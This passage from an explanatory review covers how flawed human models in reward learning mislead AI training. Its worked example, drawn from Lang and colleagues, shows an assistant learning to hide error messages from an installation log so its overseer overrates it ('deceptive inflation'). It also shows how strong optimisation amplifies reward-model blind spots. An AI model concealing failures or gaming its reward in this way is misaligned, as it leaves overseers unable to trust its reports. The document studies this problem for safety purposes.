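The weights are even weaker evidence for the psychology. *SLIME* (2026) describes them as a way to handle data with many more answers of one kind than the other. A developer with ten desirable answers for every undesirable one might weight the undesirable ones ten times as heavily, for reasons that have nothing to do with how people feel about losses. A cleaner test would keep the labels and the curve the same and change only the weight on losses, to see whether the value measured in people works best.

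Chan and colleagues used their human model to infer a reward, whereas KTO builds loss aversion into what the chatbot maximises. If loss aversion is a mistake, the chatbot learns to cater to that mistake.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, improve predictions of human comparisons while keeping the Bradley–Terry model of the human. They give the reward model four extra facts about each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal and how closely it matches the prompt. They trained ten language models on comparisons published by Anthropic, and the chance that a preferred answer outscores a rejected one rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But overseers may favour long answers even when the extra length is useless, and a reward model that predicts this more accurately gives the chatbot a clearer incentive to pad its answers.

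### Overseers who see only part of what the AI did

The errors described so far concern how people choose between things they understand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies overseers who choose sensibly but see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the overseer reads the log, but the assistant can redirect error messages so that they never appear there.

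The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Each installation has an even chance of success:

| What the assistant does | Result | What the log shows | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | – | Nothing | 0 |
| Installs and logs normally | Success | Success message | 6 |
| Installs and logs normally | Failure | Error message | −4 |
| Installs and hides errors | Success | Success message | 5 |
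| Installs and hides errors | Failure | Nothing | −5 |

The overseer suspects that the assistant may be hiding errors. When the log is empty, they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so they value an empty log at −1. When they see a success message, they also think there is a 20% chance that the assistant was hiding errors, so they value the message at 5.8.

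| | Skip | Log normally | Hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average worth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average worth to the overseer | −1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A naive machine assumes that the overseer saw everything, so it credits the assistant with the second row and trains it to hide errors. This can happen even if the overseer isn't gullible, because hiding errors stays advantageous unless they think an empty log has more than an 80% chance of concealing a failure.

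Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the overseer overestimate its behaviour more than they would overestimate the truly best behaviour, and it gets a higher score. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the assistant gives up real value to correct an overseer who underestimates it. For example, it may print pages of detail that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the overseer sees depends only on what happened, and naive training prefers a worse behaviour to a truly best one, the worse behaviour must have at least one of these faults.

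### Modelling what the overseer believes

A richer machine accounts for the overseer's beliefs. Suppose it is given that the overseer puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and that skipping is worth 0 and a visible failure −4. The empty log is worth −1, which must be 20% of the value of a hidden failure, so the machine correctly infers that a hidden failure is worth −5.

The machine still can't determine how much a success is worth under each kind of logging. The overseer sees the same message in both cases, so the machine learns only that 80% of one value plus 20% of the other makes 5.8. The true values of 6 and 5 fit, but so do 5 and 9. With the second pair, hiding errors is worth 2 on average and logging normally is worth 0.5, so even a machine with a perfect model of the overseer's beliefs might train the assistant to hide errors. The problem goes away in this case if we assume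 that hiding errors lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the installation succeeds, because then only 6 and 5 fit.

Lang and colleagues tested this approach on four simulated cases. Naive training failed in all four, while modelling the overseer's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity about the reward led the assistant to hide errors. The reward was also ambiguous in one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. In a separate example, they show that some rewards consistent with a correct belief model lead to worse behaviour than naive training does.

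The belief model may also be wrong. Keep the assumption that hiding errors always costs the same, and vary the machine's estimate of the overseer's suspicion:

| Assumed chance that an empty log hides a failure | Inferred worth of a hidden failure | What the assistant learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | Log normally |
| 20% (correct) | −5 | Log normally |
| 30% | −3.3 | Hide errors |
| 50% | −2 | Hide errors |

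The naive machine's inference is −1, so every version of the richer model above improves on it or errs on the cautious side. But above 25%, the improvement isn't enough to change what the assistant does. In this example, it is safer to assume the overseer is more trusting than they are, because the machine then infers something much worse from their mild displeasure at an empty log.

Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the belief model cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred reward. The table is consistent with this, with an inferred worth of −4.8 at 21%. The theorem also limits how much worse the machine's chosen behaviour can be, but when two options are close in worth, a modest error can still change which one it chooses.

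The overseer's beliefs also go out of date. If the assistant learns to hide every error, an empty log always means a hidden failure, and the overseer's 20% estimate becomes far too low. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the overseer knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which they consider unrealistic.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Patrick Forré, therefore replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features. A feature is something the overseer cares about, such as whether the software works or whether the assistant hid anything. The overseer's rating is the sum, over all features, of how strongly they believe the feature is present times how much they value it.

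In the installation example, suppose the overseer rates a success at 6 when they can see that nothing was hidden, and at 5.8 when they think there is a 20% chance that errors were hidden. The drop of 0.2 is 20% of the drop for errors that were certainly hidden, so the full drop is 1. The machine can then value a success with hidden errors at 5, even though the overseer never knowingly saw one. In general, this works only if the overseer's beliefs vary enough between observations for the machine to separate the features. It can't separate them if the overseer has exactly the same suspicion every time.

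The calculation also magnifies errors, because it divides by the 20%. If the overseer's second rating were 5.7 instead of 5.8, the inferred penalty for hiding would rise from 1 to 1.5. So a belief model can have high variance even where the theory guarantees a unique answer, since that guarantee assumes exact ratings.

Designers don't have a list of the features overseers use. A model with a single feature called "goodness" would fit any ratings, but to specify it, designers would already need to know how good everything is. Lang and Forré suggest taking features from the internal workings of a large AI model, in the hope that some combination of them covers what people have in mind. The proposal is theoretical and untested on real overseers.

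### When flexible models of choice pay

Belief models, and models that allow for shortcuts or for differences between people, need more data than the Bradley–Terry model. Cao and colleagues measured how well four statistical models learn, from limited data, how a person chooses. One was a logistic regression, a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are weighted sums of each option's attributes. Another was a generalised additive model, which lets each attribute's effect follow a curve. The other two were a neural network and a Gaussian process, which assumes no particular formula.

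The researchers simulated people who each chose by one of five rules, including weighted sums, Tversky's shortcut and a preference for middling values. Given 10 to 100 choices between options with four attributes, the additive model predicted best for three rules and the Gaussian process for two. The additive model beat logistic regression even when the simulated people used weighted sums, as logistic regression assumes, probably because the additive model's fitting method penalises complicated explanations, which helps when data is scarce. In a separate test with 300 choices and varying numbers of attributes, the neural network learned Tversky's shortcut best.

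The results changed with real people. Cao and colleagues used a survey in which 822 people each made 16 choices between energy policies. They fitted a separate model to ten of each person's choices and tested it on the other six. Lower scores are better, and by the paper's formula, giving every choice even odds would score 15.5:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 13.4 |
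| Logistic regression | 17.5 |
| Additive model | 20.1 |

The additive model was the best in most of the small simulations, but here it did worse than guessing. The logistic regression, like the neural network, most often got five or six of the six choices right, but it was severely overconfident. For 642 of the 822 people, it gave at least one test choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which left it without a valid score for them. It needed a prior, or some other constraint, to prevent such extreme predictions from only ten choices. Its simplicity wasn't the main problem, since it usually picked the right option.

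The scores are also slightly biased towards flexible models. They include a penalty for complexity, but Cao and colleagues base it on the number of attributes instead of the number of fitted parameters, so a neural network gets the same penalty as a logistic regression with the same number of attributes. And the study measures only predictive accuracy.

Reward models for chatbots are already very flexible in how they describe answers. Liu and colleagues explain that a common design takes a weighted sum of thousands of numbers that a language model computes for each answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama computes 4,096. Ten comparisons from one overseer can't determine 4,096 weights, so developers pool comparisons from many people. Pooling provides enough data to fit a flexible reward, but it brings back the problem of overseers who want different things. A separate model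 for each overseer is worthwhile only with many comparisons per person, or with a good prior based on everybody else.

### Why strong optimisation magnifies errors

A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still train a chatbot to behave badly. Suppose that a chatbot produces three kinds of answer. About 90% are ordinary and worth 0, and 10% are good and worth 2. One in a thousand is convincing but false and worth −5, but the reward model scores it at 6. The model scores the other two kinds correctly. Applying the formula for the ideal result of training gives:

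| Penalty τ | Share of false answers | Average score | True average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.91 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 5.84 | −4.75 |

Mild optimisation helps because the benefit from more good answers grows faster than the harm from false ones. As the penalty weakens, the exponential in the formula increasingly favours the answers with the highest scores, and here the reward model mistakenly gives its highest score to false answers. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving. A test on 1,000 typical answers would include about one false answer, so the reward model would appear 99.9% accurate.

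The same thing happens whether the mistake comes from a crude human model or a rich one. In the installation example, the naive machine scores hiding errors 1.5 units above logging normally. The machine that models the overseer's beliefs, but puts their suspicion at 30% instead of 20%, scores it 0.67 units above. Suppose the assistant starts by hiding errors in 1% of installations and otherwise logs normally:

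| Machine | Hides errors after training, τ = 1 | Hides errors after training, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4% | Almost 100% |
| Models beliefs, suspicion set at 30% | 2% | 89% |
| Models beliefs correctly | 0.4% | Almost never |

The partly wrong belief model more than halves the rate of hidden errors at τ = 1, but most of that benefit is gone at τ = 0.1. A better human model makes more optimisation tolerable, but if it still ranks a bad action first, enough optimisation will find that action.

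IPO limits this effect at any given penalty, since a win rate can't exceed 1. At τ = 1, it can't make any answer more than 2.7 times as common as before, so the false answers in the first table would rise from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. The limit applies to good answers too, so a developer who wants a bigger improvement has to weaken the penalty. At τ = 0.1, an answer can become up to about 22,000 times as common.

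Designers can also lower an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, as *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* proposes, or train several reward models and combine them. According to Oprea and Bâra, combining them makes them more robust to unfamiliar answers but doesn't remove all the blind spots that a chatbot can exploit. If every overseer reads the same incomplete log, reward models trained on their choices will probably all give a hidden failure a higher score than a visible one, so neither method would detect the mistake.
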